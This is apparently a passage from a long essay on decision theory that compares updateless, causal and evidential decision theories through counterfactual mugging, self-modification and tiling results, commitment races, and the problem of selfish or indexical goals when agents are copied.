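If Omega made the scan on Monday, nothing the agent writes on Tuesday can change it. Let q be the probability that Omega predicts payment from Monday's scan. The average results are:

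- Code that pays: 1/2 × $10,000q − 1/2 × $100 = 5,000q − 50
- Code that refuses: 1/2 × $10,000q = 5,000q

Refusing is better by $50 whatever q is, so the agent writes code that refuses in this case. A good predictor can tell from Monday's scan that the agent will write this code, so q will be close to zero and the agent will get almost nothing on tails. The agent can work this out too, but it still has no causal reason to write anything else.

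The successor therefore pays if the prediction depends on the new code and refuses if it doesn't. The date of the scan is only a rough guide to this, because if Omega scans an old backup on Wednesday, the successor will treat the scan like one made on Monday. In Newcomb's problem, the successor likewise takes one box if the prediction depends on the new code and both if it doesn't. An agent using UDT from the start would pay in both versions of the mugging.

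If Omega is accurate, an EDT agent instead writes code that pays. Writing that code is evidence that Monday's scan showed an agent about to write it, so paying is again worth $4,950. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) points out this difference between the two successors. But if an EDT agent has already seen the coin land heads when it rewrites itself, it gains nothing by paying for that toss, so its successor will refuse.

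EDT agents have a further reason not to rewrite themselves as UDT agents. Finnveden argues in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* that an EDT agent's successor will try to benefit the agents whose choices were correlated with its parent's at the time of the rewriting, and will look for evidence about who they were. It won't cooperate with agents just because their choices are correlated with its own.

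For example, suppose the successor will play a Prisoner's Dilemma against a machine that closely resembles it but is quite unlike its parent. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A successor that decided for itself by EDT would treat its own choice as evidence of the machine's choice, and cooperate. But the parent's choice is not evidence of what the machine will do. If the machine cooperates with probability r, a successor ordered to defect gets 5r + (1 − r) on average, and one ordered to cooperate gets 3r. The parent prefers to order defection because it yields 1 + r more.

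### Whether an updateless agent would stay that way

CDT recommends its own replacement when an agent expects to face Newcomb's problem. Many people assumed that UDT would never do this, but Demski wrote in *In defense of open-minded UDT* that he knew of no proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) offers some first proofs, which it describes as mathematical sketches.

A set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them over time, by analogy with a tile that repeats across a floor. Some of the agent's possible actions are self-modifications, which force it to respond to a later observation in a particular way. For each self-modification, the agent has another action that looks the same to observers but leaves it unmodified. For example, a robot that can resolder its own circuits can also pretend to.

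The simplest theorem concerns UDT1.1, the version that chooses a whole policy at once. It assumes the world is fair, meaning that the value of a policy depends only on the outward behaviour it produces. An agent in a fair world can lose value by walking east, but not by running code in C++ rather than Python. For any policy that includes self-modifications, there is another that produces the same behaviour without them. For example, a robot that would solder its own circuits can instead pretend to, and later do whatever the soldering would have made it do. The two policies have the same value in a fair world, so a UDT1.1 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

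Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that chooses everything at once has no later decision to trust. A realistic agent has to trust its later self without being able to predict exactly what it will do. UDT1 is closer to this situation because it chooses one output at a time. They first prove that UDT1 is stable if they assume away coordination failures, such as those that can cost an agent $10 when it must name $10 or $20. They then object that such an agent would trust itself only because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good.

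Their main theorem has the agent reason about how its later self decides. Suppose that it is considering a self-modification that would force its later self to output b. The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Forcing b is worth the same as performing the harmless double now and having the later self output b anyway.
2. This is worth no more than the best combination of a present action and a later output.
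3. The agent expects to do at least as well if its later self works out its own half of the best combination.
4. That half is also what the later self would choose by UDT1's usual rule.
5. The agent knows that its later self will follow that rule, so it can expect to do at least as well by leaving it alone.

The theorem covers only self-modifications that change a single output and don't force any others. Demski and colleagues also admit that the third line rests on a strong assumption, that the agent knows how good its later choice will be without knowing what the choice is.

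The first line is also open to doubt. In the comments on Demski's earlier essay, Finnveden argued that UDT probably isn't stable, for much the same reason that an EDT agent doesn't write a copy of itself. An agent's later decision may be correlated with things that its earlier decision to force that choice is not. Demski replied that a proof could assume the correlations are the same. Finnveden agreed that this would probably defeat the counterexample, but thought it was a big assumption in practice. The theorem treats the earlier and later decisions as interchangeable, but a person deciding how to program an AI is probably correlated mostly with other people, while the AI deciding the same thing a thousand years later is probably correlated mostly with other AIs.

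Even if we accept all the assumptions, the theorems don't show that an agent using CDT or EDT would become updateless, because they only concern agents that already are. An updateless agent also judges every possible change by its own prior, so its stability isn't a sign that the prior is good.

### Keeping old beliefs

The rule in the third step doesn't specify the date from which the agent should judge its commitments. A different date can lead to a different policy, as with the two programmers, one of whom had glimpsed the coin.

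Demski and colleagues describe a mugging in which the coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely beforehand, and the agent watches some practice tosses. Omega then asks for $10 if the official toss lands heads and may pay $100 if it lands tails. If there are ten practice tosses and they all land heads, the probability that the next toss lands heads is 11/12.

If Omega predicts what the agent would do after seeing ten heads, paying has an expected cost of 11/12 × $10, or $9.17, and an expected gain of 1/12 × $100, or $8.33. Even an agent that has been updateless since before the practice tosses would therefore refuse, because its policy can depend on how those tosses landed.

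But Omega might instead consider every sequence of practice tosses that the agent could have seen, and pay out with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying. Ten heads in a row had a prior probability of 1/11, so a policy of paying after ten heads adds 1/11 to this chance. An agent whose prior dates from before the practice tosses compares a gain and a cost:

- Gain: 1/2 × 1/11 × $100 = $4.55
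- Cost: 1/11 × 11/12 × $10 = $0.83

This agent pays. Another agent, which saw the same tosses and follows the same rule but stopped updating after the practice tosses, refuses. It starts out certain that it saw ten heads, so its expected gain is 1/12 × 1/11 × $100, or $0.76, and its expected cost is $9.17.

Choosing the earliest possible date doesn't solve the problem. According to *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, some supporters would use a prior from before the agent existed, in case other agents reasoned about its code when deciding whether to create it. Such a prior would contain almost no information about our universe. The essay adds that if the prior also covers mathematics, the agent might follow a bad strategy forever because of an early mistake in arithmetic.

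Demski's *In defense of open-minded UDT* gives two examples of what can go wrong. In one, Omega comes back every week to ask for another $100, using the same coin toss each time. If the coin had landed tails, Omega would have paid $10,000 for every week in which it predicted that the agent would pay. An updateless agent pays every week, since each payment looks as good from the prior as the first did. After a hundred weeks, it has lost $10,000 for the sake of an outcome it knew all along had not happened. Demski suspects that many readers who would pay once will start to feel foolish, especially if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. Some commenters thought that UDT handled the case perfectly well.

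In the other example, the agent's prior gives a 50% chance of being born in Lizard World, where lizards reward anyone whose policy is to refuse counterfactual muggings. If the reward is worth more than $4,950, an updateless agent on Earth refuses Omega, even though it can see that there are no lizards. One reader objected that a broad prior would also include worlds that reward the opposite policy. Demski conceded that he had overstated the problem but doubted that everything would cancel out.

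He suggests a compromise in which the agent uses UDT with a prior that slowly catches up with the evidence. For example, an agent whose prior always includes what it knew a year ago will pay the weekly mugger for about a year and then stop. However, before the toss, this agent would rather be an agent that keeps paying, so it has a reason to make itself fully updateless. Demski answers that this reason depends on trusting the prior. An agent that starts with a broad prior may notice how much nonsense the prior contains and rewrite itself to be *less* updateless.

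This undermines the convergence argument more than the choice of a date does. An agent that mistrusts its earlier beliefs has a reason to leave some decisions to a later self that knows more, and the argument doesn't determine how many.

### Commitment races

Soto argues that every agent faces this tradeoff. Letting your action depend on a piece of information helps you when the information is useful, but it can also let other agents exploit you.

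His example is the game of Chicken, in which each player either insists or yields. Suppose that if one insists and the other yields, the one who insists gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each gets 3 if both yield and −5 if both insist. A cautious player might wait to see what the other does, and yield only if the other insists. But if the other player knows this, she will insist, and the cautious player will get 1.

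Each player therefore has a reason to commit before learning anything about the other. If a player's prior gives a 90% chance that the other will yield, committing to insist is worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 5 = 3.1, while yielding is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. If both players have this prior and commit to insisting, they each get −5. This is a commitment race, in which each agent rushes to commit before it learns something that would make it yield. Two exact copies who knew they were copies would avoid this outcome, because they would compare both insisting with both yielding. Agents with different code or different priors can't rely on this reasoning.

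Yudkowsky objected in the comments that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it can learn anything and then respond as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said the tradeoff was about whether the agent's actions should depend on the information. The agent has to settle this using its prior, so agents with different priors may choose policies that work badly together. This reply seems right, since an updateless agent can still have been wrong about the other player even if it never regrets what it learns.

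Another suggestion is that an updateless player should punish an opponent who has committed to insisting. If she also insists with probability s, the opponent gets 4 − 9s on average, which is less than the 3 he would get if both yielded when s is above 1/9. At s = 1/9, her own average falls from 1 to 1/3, a fairly small loss. But the threat works only if the opponent predicts it before he commits, and if the two agree about which of them is the bully. Soto notes that agents may have different ideas of what is fair.

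One reader proposed that agents should update on the results of their own calculations but not on what they observe. Such agents would have no reason to avoid thinking. Soto doubted that a sharp line separates the two kinds of information, and that every other agent would respect it. The reader was willing to lose some value in exchange for a simpler theory.

Soto thinks there is a less than 50% chance that most superintelligent AIs will converge on the same degree of updatelessness and coordinate easily as a result. His argument that they might not converge seems stronger than any estimate of how likely they are to converge, since nobody knows what priors such agents would have.

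### A CDT agent among UDT agents

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai described a case in which a CDT agent does not want to become updateless. Two UDT agents and one CDT agent are paired at random for a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and none of them can tell which kind of opponent it has.

The payoffs are the same as before: 3 each if both agents cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects. A UDT agent is equally likely to meet the other UDT agent or the CDT agent. If the UDT agents cooperate, each expects 1/2 × 3 + 1/2 × 0, or 1.5. If they defect, each gets 1. So they cooperate, and the CDT agent defects and gets 5. If the CDT agent became a UDT agent, all three would cooperate and it would get only 3.

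CDT agents' advantage also appears in large populations. If a fraction c of the agents use CDT, UDT agents cooperate as long as 3(1 − c) is more than 1, which means c is below 2/3. They then average 3 − 3c, while CDT agents average 5 − 4c, which is always higher. When c is above 2/3, everyone defects and gets 1.

One commenter thought this was no objection to UDT, because it always helps if other people think your choice is linked to theirs when you know it isn't. Another suggested that a minority of UDT agents could do the same thing. If 99% of UDT agents were in blue rooms and 1% in red rooms, those in red rooms could defect against the majority, who would still have a reason to cooperate with each other. The advantage would then come from belonging to a small group rather than from using CDT. But Dai pointed out that the original case isn't symmetrical, because a lone UDT agent among CDT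 agents gains nothing.

The CDT agent's advantage also depends on anonymity. If the others could read its code and defected against it, it would get 1 instead of 5. It would then have a causal reason to rewrite itself as an agent they would cooperate with, since mutual cooperation would give it 3.

Dai's case is consistent with the first step of the convergence argument. The CDT agent wants to defect both before and after it meets its opponent, so it has no conflict with its later self that rewriting itself would resolve. But the case does show that an agent can reflect on its decision theory, understand UDT fully, and still have good reason by its own standards not to adopt it. The UDT agents have no reason to change either. If one of them decided to switch to CDT, the other would make the same decision, and each would get 1 instead of 1.5.

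### After the agent has updated

The convergence argument gives an agent a reason to commit only before it learns how the coin landed. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* distinguishes four reasons why an agent that wasn't born updateless might still act as if it were. These reasons support the same choice in many ordinary muggings, but different choices when the agent never had a chance to commit, or when the "coin" is a mathematical fact that it has always known.

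| Reason for paying | Does it apply with no earlier chance to commit? | Does it apply to a mathematical fact known from the start? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent committed itself to a general rule | No | No |
| It cares about what happens in worlds it doesn't observe | Yes, if it gives enough weight to the other branch | Only if it cares about impossible worlds |
| It may be in Omega's simulation | Yes | Unclear |
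| It rejects the other decision theories | Yes, if it adopts full UDT | Only if it also has a reason to keep a prior from before it knew |

Someone who cares about worlds she doesn't observe may pay without any commitment. Suppose she values a dollar in the tails world at v times a dollar in her own. Paying is then worth it if 10,000v is more than 100, which only requires v to be above 0.01. She might care about the tails world because she thinks both outcomes of the toss really happen. It is much harder to care about a world in which a digit of pi is different, because there is no such world. An orthodox CDT agent can't use this reason even for an ordinary coin, since its payment doesn't cause anything in the other branch.

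The possibility of being in a simulation can persuade a CDT agent to give something up, depending on what Omega simulates. Suppose the agent wants paperclips, and Omega predicts its choice by simulating an otherwise identical agent that wants staples. The simulated agent has no reason to give up anything for paperclips outside the simulation, so a CDT agent may refuse whether it is simulated or real. Omega might also run only a rough simulation, whose answers differ from the real agent's.

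The fourth reason is that all the alternatives seem worse. According to the essay, most of the case for UDT rests on this, because updateful theories have to rely on doubtful assumptions about self-location. But the essay leaves open whether those theories can be repaired, and someone who adopts UDT for this reason still has to choose a prior.

A critic can reject all four. In one exchange with Dai, a critic who cares only about the real world said he saw no independent reason for his choices to fit his earlier plans. Dai was puzzled about why you would ever want to overrule a later self who has the same values and knows more about which world is real. The critic replied that the later self is in a different position. Suppose a driver will rescue you from the desert only if she predicts that you'll pay her when you reach a cash machine. Before the ride, you benefit from being someone who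 will pay. At the cash machine, you have already had the ride and would be better off keeping the money.

This explains how an agent can want to bind its later self without having different values, but it doesn't give the later self a reason to comply if the agent never bound it. *Two Types of Updatelessness* makes a related distinction between two types of problem. In the first, an agent is itself better off if it decides from its earlier point of view. In the second, which includes counterfactual mugging, the gain goes to another possible self that the agent no longer believes in, so how good the policy looks depends entirely on the prior. A theory can recommend the earlier point of view in the first type but not the second.

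*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests that paying is a way of cooperating with your past self, and that such cooperation isn't part of decision theory. On this view, someone who has seen heads might pay for much the same reason that people keep promises after they have received the benefit. This makes paying easier to understand, but an agent that feels no loyalty to its past self and refuses to pay isn't making a mistake about its expected payoff.

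Dai no longer fully endorses UDT, though he still prefers it to any other specific approach he knows. He says that if his future self follows something like it, it will be because that self thinks it is right, not because of an earlier commitment. He is even less willing to see UDT built into AIs, because if it is reflectively consistent, they would never stop using it.

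## What becomes of goals that mention "me"

An agent that rewrites its decision procedure usually intends to keep its goals. An agent that adopts UDT can't always do this, because UDT cannot express indexical goals, whose content depends on who holds them, such as "that I survive".

Suppose the woman and her copy are in their two rooms, and a nurse is about to give a painful injection to whoever is in Room 2. Each woman hopes to be spared, but only the one in Room 1 will be. Both outcomes are part of a single history. UDT's utility function, U, takes a whole history, with nobody in it marked as "me", and returns one number, so it can't rate this history as good for one woman and bad for the other. Lewis's version can, because it gives each centred world its own utility.

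Dai lists this problem first among the open questions in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. He says that indexical values are not reflectively consistent, and that UDT avoids this problem only by assuming that the agent has none. But humans seem to have them.

As Dai has pointed out, U can give one copy more weight than another, as long as the weights never change with what the agent observes. But the two women run the same code, so they have the same U. If U gives weight only to the woman in Room 1, the woman in Room 2 will also want whatever is best for the woman in Room 1, and will take the injection to save the other woman from a bruise.

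One critic suggested that many disputes between CDT and the updateless theories are about preferences, since a CDT agent cares only about the copy it finds itself to be, while an updateless agent cares about all of them. Another reader objected that a prisoner who plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against her twin can cooperate without caring about the twin, because she knows that they will choose alike. The objection is correct for that game, where each twin benefits from the choice they share, but it doesn't apply when one copy has to lose something so that another can gain.

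Lewis's method has the opposite gap. Nolan points out that people have desires about worlds in which they never exist. He would much rather that his parents had lived happily without children than that kidnappers had killed them before he was conceived. A centred world has to mark someone as "me", and Nolan is in neither of these worlds. A person may want to avoid pain, which is hard to express in UDT, and also want her parents to have been happy whether or not she was born, which is hard to express in centred worlds.

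### One unit or two

Dai gave his clearest example of the instability in the comments on his essay *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011). A reader had doubted that counterfactual mugging has a right answer, so Dai offered a case without a mugger.

A machine is about to copy an egoist. Afterwards, one of the two copies will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy.

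| Choice | Pleasure for the copy who chooses | Pleasure for the other copy |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 1 | 0 |
| Give | 0 | 2 |

Before the copying, the egoist expects both copies to be continuations of himself. He wants the chooser to give, since his future selves will then have two units between them instead of one. But if the chooser is still an egoist, it will keep, because it gets one unit by keeping and none by giving. The egoist therefore has a reason to turn himself into some other kind of agent before he enters the machine.

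Both copies exist here. In counterfactual mugging, by contrast, the money goes to someone in a branch that didn't happen, so a critic can say that this person doesn't exist. The chooser disagrees with the egoist only because "my pleasure", which used to cover both copies, now refers to one of them. The chooser is not mistaken about any fact and hasn't ruled out a world that the egoist cared about.

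The argument assumes that the egoist cares about both copies beforehand. Let s be the share of his concern that goes to the copy who will choose. Keeping is then worth s and giving is worth 2(1 − s), so he wants the chooser to give only if s is below 2/3. For someone who believes that only the original will be him and knows that the original will choose, s is 1, so he and his later self both prefer keeping.

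Some people feel this way about copies. One LessWrong contributor accepted that two identical copies are the same agent in decision theory, but said he would still care which one was killed. He has less reason to change himself before the copying, but UDT can't express his preference either.

### Three ways to build a selfish agent

*Where do selfish values come from?* approaches the problem by asking how someone could design a selfish agent.

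One way to make an agent selfish is to make its utility depend on its own perceptions. Dai's example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and tries to maximise the reward it perceives. A reader thought that this removed any mystery about human selfishness, because you are connected only to your own nervous system and feel only your own pains. Dai replied that he had already listed this explanation and that it leads to further problems. A perception-based agent refuses to pay the counterfactual mugger, and it keeps the one unit of pleasure even though it earlier wanted its copy to give that unit up.

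Readers disagreed about whether AIXI itself would refuse the mugger. One considered a simplified AIXI with only two possible environments, one for each result of the coin toss, each with probability 1/2. Once this simplified version learns the result, it gives the matching environment a probability of 1 and refuses. The full AIXI is harder to assess because it isn't computable, so an exact copy of it can't appear in any of the computable environments it considers. It is therefore unclear how to explain to it that someone has predicted its choice.

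The designer could instead put a detailed description of the agent into a fixed utility function. UDT can use this kind of goal because a sufficiently detailed description refers to the same individual no matter who reads it. The agent will also have no reason to change the goal later. But Dai doesn't think human selfishness could have started this way, since nobody is born with a detailed description of herself in her brain.

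A commenter answered that a pointer would be enough. A computer can store the position of data in a file without storing a description of the data, and that position leads to the right place as long as it stays on the same computer. Likewise, an infant's goal could refer to whichever person it is in. This seems to explain how a baby could care about itself, but a pointer has the same weakness as the word "me". If someone copies the whole computer, each stored position will lead to the data on its own machine. Similarly, if a person whose goal relies on a pointer is copied, the two copies will disagree about who should get the pleasure.

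Dai's remaining design starts out caring about everyone. Each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

For example, suppose eight people each see a different sequence of three binary digits. The woman who will see 101 starts out caring equally about all eight people.

| What she has seen | People she still cares about | Number |
|---|---|---|
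| Nothing yet | Everyone | 8 |
| 1 | 100, 101, 110, 111 | 4 |
| 10 | 100, 101 | 2 |
| 101 | 101 | 1 |

By the end, she is an egoist, although nobody has given her a description of herself. She also disagrees with her earlier selves. Suppose that once she has seen all three digits, she can either take three units of pleasure for herself or give 100 and 101 two units each. After two digits, she would have preferred the second option, because it gives the people she then cared about a total of four units instead of three. After the third digit, she chooses the first option because it gives her three units instead of two.

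### Freezing, rewinding or keeping

An AI with this design could foresee the problem and stop its values from changing. If it does this after two digits, it will keep caring about 100 and 101, whatever it sees next. Dai calls the result a static copy of its current values. The AI then has a fixed utility function, and UDT can represent its goal.

It won't go further and restore its concern for all eight people. Suppose it can give two units to each of the two people who have seen 10, or one unit to each of the eight. Under its frozen values, the first option is worth four units and the second is worth two. Under the values it had before seeing the first digit, the first is still worth four, but the second is worth eight. An AI that judges a change by its current values therefore expects to lose by restoring its earlier ones, because it would then choose the second option.

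Dai thinks that a human might rewind anyway. People judge themselves by both their current values and something he calls "normativity" or "philosophy", which he finds mysterious. A woman who noticed that her concern had narrowed from eight people to two might decide that this was a mistake and want to undo it. If she went back to before her first observation, she would no longer be selfish at all.

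She might also keep her changing values and put up with the conflicts they cause. Dai suggests she could defend this by saying she values a way of deciding that isn't too alien to her. He leaves open which of the three options she should choose.

Freezing is the easiest to justify to the person who does it, but its result depends on when she does it. If everyone freezes after one digit, they form two groups of four, each looking after its own members. If they wait until the second digit, they form four groups of two. An updateless agent has the same problem when choosing the date of its prior.

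In a later discussion, another contributor took a position close to freezing. He thought you should resolve to keep caring about your copies even after you learn which one you are, but he saw no particular reason to undo earlier changes. He argued that if chance will turn your preferences into either A or B, it would be worth giving something up to have a suitable mixture of the two instead. This fits the woman who has seen two digits. The next digit will leave her caring only about 100 or only about 101, and her current preferences are the mixture.

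A reader objected that freezing looks much like brainwashing if we think of the later selves as separate agents with their own preferences. Another pointed out that the later selves could often make mutually beneficial trades without freezing, as long as they reason alike. On this view, freezing mostly adds one-way transfers, from selves well placed to give help to selves well placed to receive it. For example, among the egoist's copies, the chooser gives up one unit and gets nothing, so a trade between the copies wouldn't produce the result the egoist wanted.

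Perhaps people don't have selfish values in the first place. A reader of Dai's essay wondered whether we just tacitly and falsely assume that other people's experiences are less real than our own. If so, rewinding would correct a factual error. To show how hard this is to settle, the reader imagined a machine that makes paperclips because it can't stop believing that whatever produces the most paperclips also produces the most staples. We could say that it wants paperclips, or that it wants staples and is confused. He suspected that choosing between such descriptions of a human is partly a moral judgement, which neuroscience can't settle.

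### Updating as a loss of concern

The design in which concern narrows resembles ordinary conditioning, except that the agent drops people from consideration instead of worlds. Some writers think conditioning itself can be understood as a change in what the agent cares about.

The algebra allows this. Let 1(w) be 1 if the evidence E is true in world w, and 0 if it is false. An updateful agent's expected utility for an act a is then

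Σ P(w | E) × U(a, w) = [1 / P(E)] × Σ P(w) × 1(w) × U(a, w).

As with the urn, dividing by P(E) never affects the choice, so only the zero for each world in which E is false matters. We can multiply the world's probability by that zero, so that the agent believes the world isn't actual, or multiply its utility by it, so that the agent keeps its old probabilities but no longer cares what happens there. The agent chooses the same act in both cases, so we can't determine from its choices which description is right.

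A commenter in a related discussion suggested a convention that probabilities should represent what is true of the world and utilities should represent what is true of the agent. Under this convention, seeing a coin land heads should change the agent's probabilities, since the coin is part of the world. This is the natural way to describe the agent, but choosing it doesn't change what we would predict the agent will do.

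We could also say that an agent who updates is indifferent to worlds in which it doesn't exist as a conscious observer. As a general account of what people want, this conflicts with Nolan's example, since he cares what happened to his parents in a world without him. Dai asked whether concern could shrink without disappearing. He also suggested a utility function with two parts, one about other people, which never changes, and one about oneself, which changes with each observation. A person with this function could care about her parents in every world and about her own pain only in this one.

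To show the effect of reduced concern, Dai changed the prize in counterfactual mugging from $10,000 to $101. An updateless agent still pays $100 on heads, because the policy gains it 50 cents on average. If the agent values a dollar in the tails world at v times a dollar in its own, it pays only if 101v is more than 100, which requires v to be above 0.99. With the original prize, v only had to be above 0.01. Someone who cares slightly less about the world she isn't in will therefore act like an updateless agent when the prize is much larger than the payment, but like an updateful one when the two are nearly equal.

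An updateless agent's choices also fit more than one description. The usual one is that the agent cares about every possible world in proportion to its prior. Another is that it cares only about one small feature of the actual world, whether its present act maximises a certain fixed function. The formulas and the acts are the same under both descriptions, so an agent that pays the mugger need not have any feelings about people in the tails world.

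If updating can be a change in concern, selfish agents aren't the only ones that will conflict with their earlier selves. Non-indexical values, which don't mention the agent, are also inconsistent if the agent updates, as a reader suggested in reply to Dai's 2023 list. Suppose a woman wants only for a certain hospital to have as much money as possible, and Omega plays the mugging game with the hospital's funds. Before the toss, she wants to be someone who pays, but if she updates on seeing heads, she refuses.

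The word "indexical" can cover both problems, because "the actual world" also refers to something different depending on where you are. In another exchange, someone asked Dai whether by indexical values he meant a special concern for the real world over counterfactual ones, and not just egoism. Dai agreed that an altruist with that concern could also reject UDT, but he wasn't convinced that anyone should be altruistic in that way.

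The woman who supports the hospital can solve her problem by no longer updating, without changing her goal. This doesn't work for the egoist, because no evidence rules out any world when the machine copies him, so he has to change what he wants in order to agree with his copies.

### Rewriting the goal

A selfish person who wanted to use UDT would have to replace "me" with something that a whole history can settle. She could use a fixed description of one person. Or she could add up the welfare of everyone whom "me" might pick out, or take the average. In the discussion of MacAskill's Bomb example, a commenter suggested adding. If u(h, i) is how good the history h is for her when she is person i, her new utility function is

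U(h) = Σ u(h, i), summed over every person i whom "me" might pick out.

For an average, she divides this by the number of those people.

These goals lead to the same choices in ordinary life, but they can lead to different ones when there are copies. Suppose her welfare will be 10 if nobody copies her. If a machine copies her, the two women will have to share what she owns. They can share it equally, which gives each a welfare of 6, or the original can keep almost everything, which gives her a welfare of 11 and the copy 1.

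| What happens | Fixed description of the original | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copy | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A copy, equal shares | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| A copy, unequal shares | 11 | 12 | 6 |

A woman with the fixed description wants the machine to copy her as long as the original keeps almost everything. A woman who adds up the welfare of both women wants to be copied and doesn't mind how they divide things. A woman who averages their welfare would rather not be copied. Suppose the machine has already made a copy with a welfare of 1. If that copy painlessly ceased to exist, the average would rise from 6 to 11.

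Another possible rule is that only the best-off copy matters. Vanessa Kosoy, who replied to Dai's 2023 post with her own theory of agents, mentions this rule but says she doesn't like it. Some philosophers of personal identity think that a person who splits in two doesn't survive. On that view, someone who cares only about her own survival would give both rows with a copy a value of zero.

The egoist with one or two units of pleasure to distribute doesn't have to choose between the sum and the average. There are two copies whatever he does, so giving is better by either measure, with a total of 2 rather than 1 and an average of 1 rather than 1/2. The choice between sum and average matters when the number of people can vary, as it does in Sleeping Beauty's bets.

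Someone who averages must also decide whom to include, as in the coupon bets. Dai read an early version of Armstrong's theory as telling a selfish agent to average over only the people who, for all she knows, might be her, and he replied with an example. Experimenters take a hundred people off the street and toss a coin. They tell ninety-nine of them how it landed and tell the other one the opposite. You hear "heads". How much would you pay for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads?

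If the goal is to maximize the average gain among people who have heard "heads", the ticket is worth buying only below 50 cents, even though almost everyone hears the truth and 99 cents seems the obvious limit. Suppose everyone who hears "heads" buys at price x. If the coin landed heads, there are ninety-nine of them and each gains 1 − x. If it landed tails, there is only one, who loses x. The two cases are equally likely beforehand, so the expected average gain is ½ − x, and hearing "heads" has no effect on what a person will pay.

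Averaging over all hundred people gives the obvious answer, since 99(1 − x) is more than x whenever x is below 0.99. Armstrong replied that someone who averages only over those who heard "heads" should also take into account that hearing it is much more likely if the coin landed heads. This also brings the price back to 99 cents, but it requires updating. An agent who doesn't update therefore needs to average over a group that stays the same whatever she observes.

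She can't always work out how to rewrite the goal by asking what she would have committed to beforehand. *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* points out that this test doesn't apply to people the incubator creates after the coin toss. The essay's argument favoured a price of 2/3 for selfish agents and led Armstrong to return to the subject in 2014.

In 2014 he concluded that the question of what a selfish agent should do is badly posed. Everyday selfishness is concern for one person who changes slowly and has a single future, so it doesn't cover worlds with copies in them. It is only part of a utility function, and we can complete it in many ways that all fit the cases from which we learned the word "selfish". He compares calling an agent selfish to calling a human being a featherless biped, which is true but leaves out most of the definition.

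Armstrong thinks each theory of personal identity corresponds to one way of completing the function. A person who identifies with her memories and character will step into a teleporter that scans her, builds a copy far away and destroys the original. A person who identifies with her body may refuse. This view makes some puzzles easier, such as the one in which a lawyer remembers being a student, and an old woman remembers being the lawyer but has forgotten being the student. If memory makes a person who she is, the student seems to be both the same person as the old woman and not the same. The contradiction disappears if the case is described by whom each one cares about, because the student can care about the old woman even if the old woman doesn't care about the student.

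A reader replied that there may be a best answer even when people disagree about unusual cases. People who agree to call sparrows, crows and pigeons "birds" might argue when they first see a penguin, but one side may still be right. This is a fair criticism of Armstrong's reasoning. However, biologists can discover that birds share a common ancestry, and nobody has suggested a similar discovery that would show that a selfish woman should average instead of add.

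Armstrong thinks we can rule out some selfish goals by their own standards. For example, suppose a CDT agent values all its future selves but no other copies. If a machine is going to duplicate the agent, the agent wants its duplicates to help each other, but each duplicate will value only its own future. To get what it wants now, the agent has to give them selfish values different from its own. It could avoid this by using UDT, making a commitment or valuing all copies equally.

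By this test, many non-indexical goals are stable and most selfish ones aren't. But stability is not enough to recommend a goal, because an agent who doesn't value her past or future selves at all also passes the test. She might walk off a cliff, and she would never see a reason to change her goals.

### Whether selfishness is a mistake

The Bomb example from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* tests how far a selfish person should go along with these changes. The predictor predicts your choice by simulating you, and UDT seems to recommend taking the Left box and burning rather than paying $100 for the Right one. Dai, who usually defended the updateless side, wrote that one version of the argument works, at least against using UDT for humans.

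His point depends on what the simulation sees. If it sees an empty Left box, you can have a policy of taking Left when Left is empty and Right when Left contains a bomb. The predictor will then expect you to take Left, so you will see a bomb only if she has made an error. In that case, under UDT you would also take Right.

Suppose instead that the simulation sees a bomb. It must see one in the version in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, because the prediction is about what you do when you see a bomb. In that version, you are also the last person in the universe and know that nobody will ever predict you again, so you can't be choosing for the sake of your reputation. Let q be your probability of being the real person rather than the simulation, and let burning be as bad for you as losing B dollars.

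- If you care only about yourself, taking Left costs you qB and taking Right costs you 100q. The simulation ends as soon as it has chosen, so its choice doesn't matter to it. You should take Right for any q above zero.
- Under UDT, a policy of taking Left costs B only if the predictor makes a mistake, which happens once in a trillion trillion cases. A policy of taking Right costs $100 almost every time. You should take Left unless burning is worse than losing $10²⁶.

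A commenter replied that even a selfish person would commit to taking Left if she could do so before opening her eyes. Dai agreed, but said she could answer that she had made no such commitment and that taking Right was rational given her values. He didn't know how to reply to her unless someone could show that those values were wrong.

The same commenter proposed that she adopt UDT on the spot and count only copies in her own position, which would give her a goal that UDT can use. Dai saw nothing wrong with this, but he said she would then be selfish in a different and perhaps alien way, because she would care about everyone in a certain predicament instead of about herself. She might reasonably want to think for a long time before agreeing to that, and UDT would not fit her values in the meantime. Without technology for editing her mind, she probably couldn't make the change binding anyway.

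Kosoy is less sympathetic to indexical goals. Her theory allows agents that care only about their own observations, but when several copies exist, they all value each other equally. She doesn't think this makes the theory a bad model of human values. She argues that it is always sensible to commit in advance to caring about your copies, so a person who doesn't care about them is being irrational.

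She compares the failure to hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls steeply over the first short delay and more slowly after that. Suppose someone divides the value of any reward by 1 plus the number of days they must wait for it. Offered 10 units in nine days or 15 in ten, they prefer the 15, because 15/11 is about 1.36 and 10/10 is 1. Nine days later, they prefer the 10, which they can now have immediately, because the 15 is still a day away and worth 15/2, or 7.5. If they instead took off the same percentage for each day, the two rewards would keep the same ranking on every date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes how preferences with this kind of problem can lead to a series of decisions that serves a person's lasting concerns very badly.

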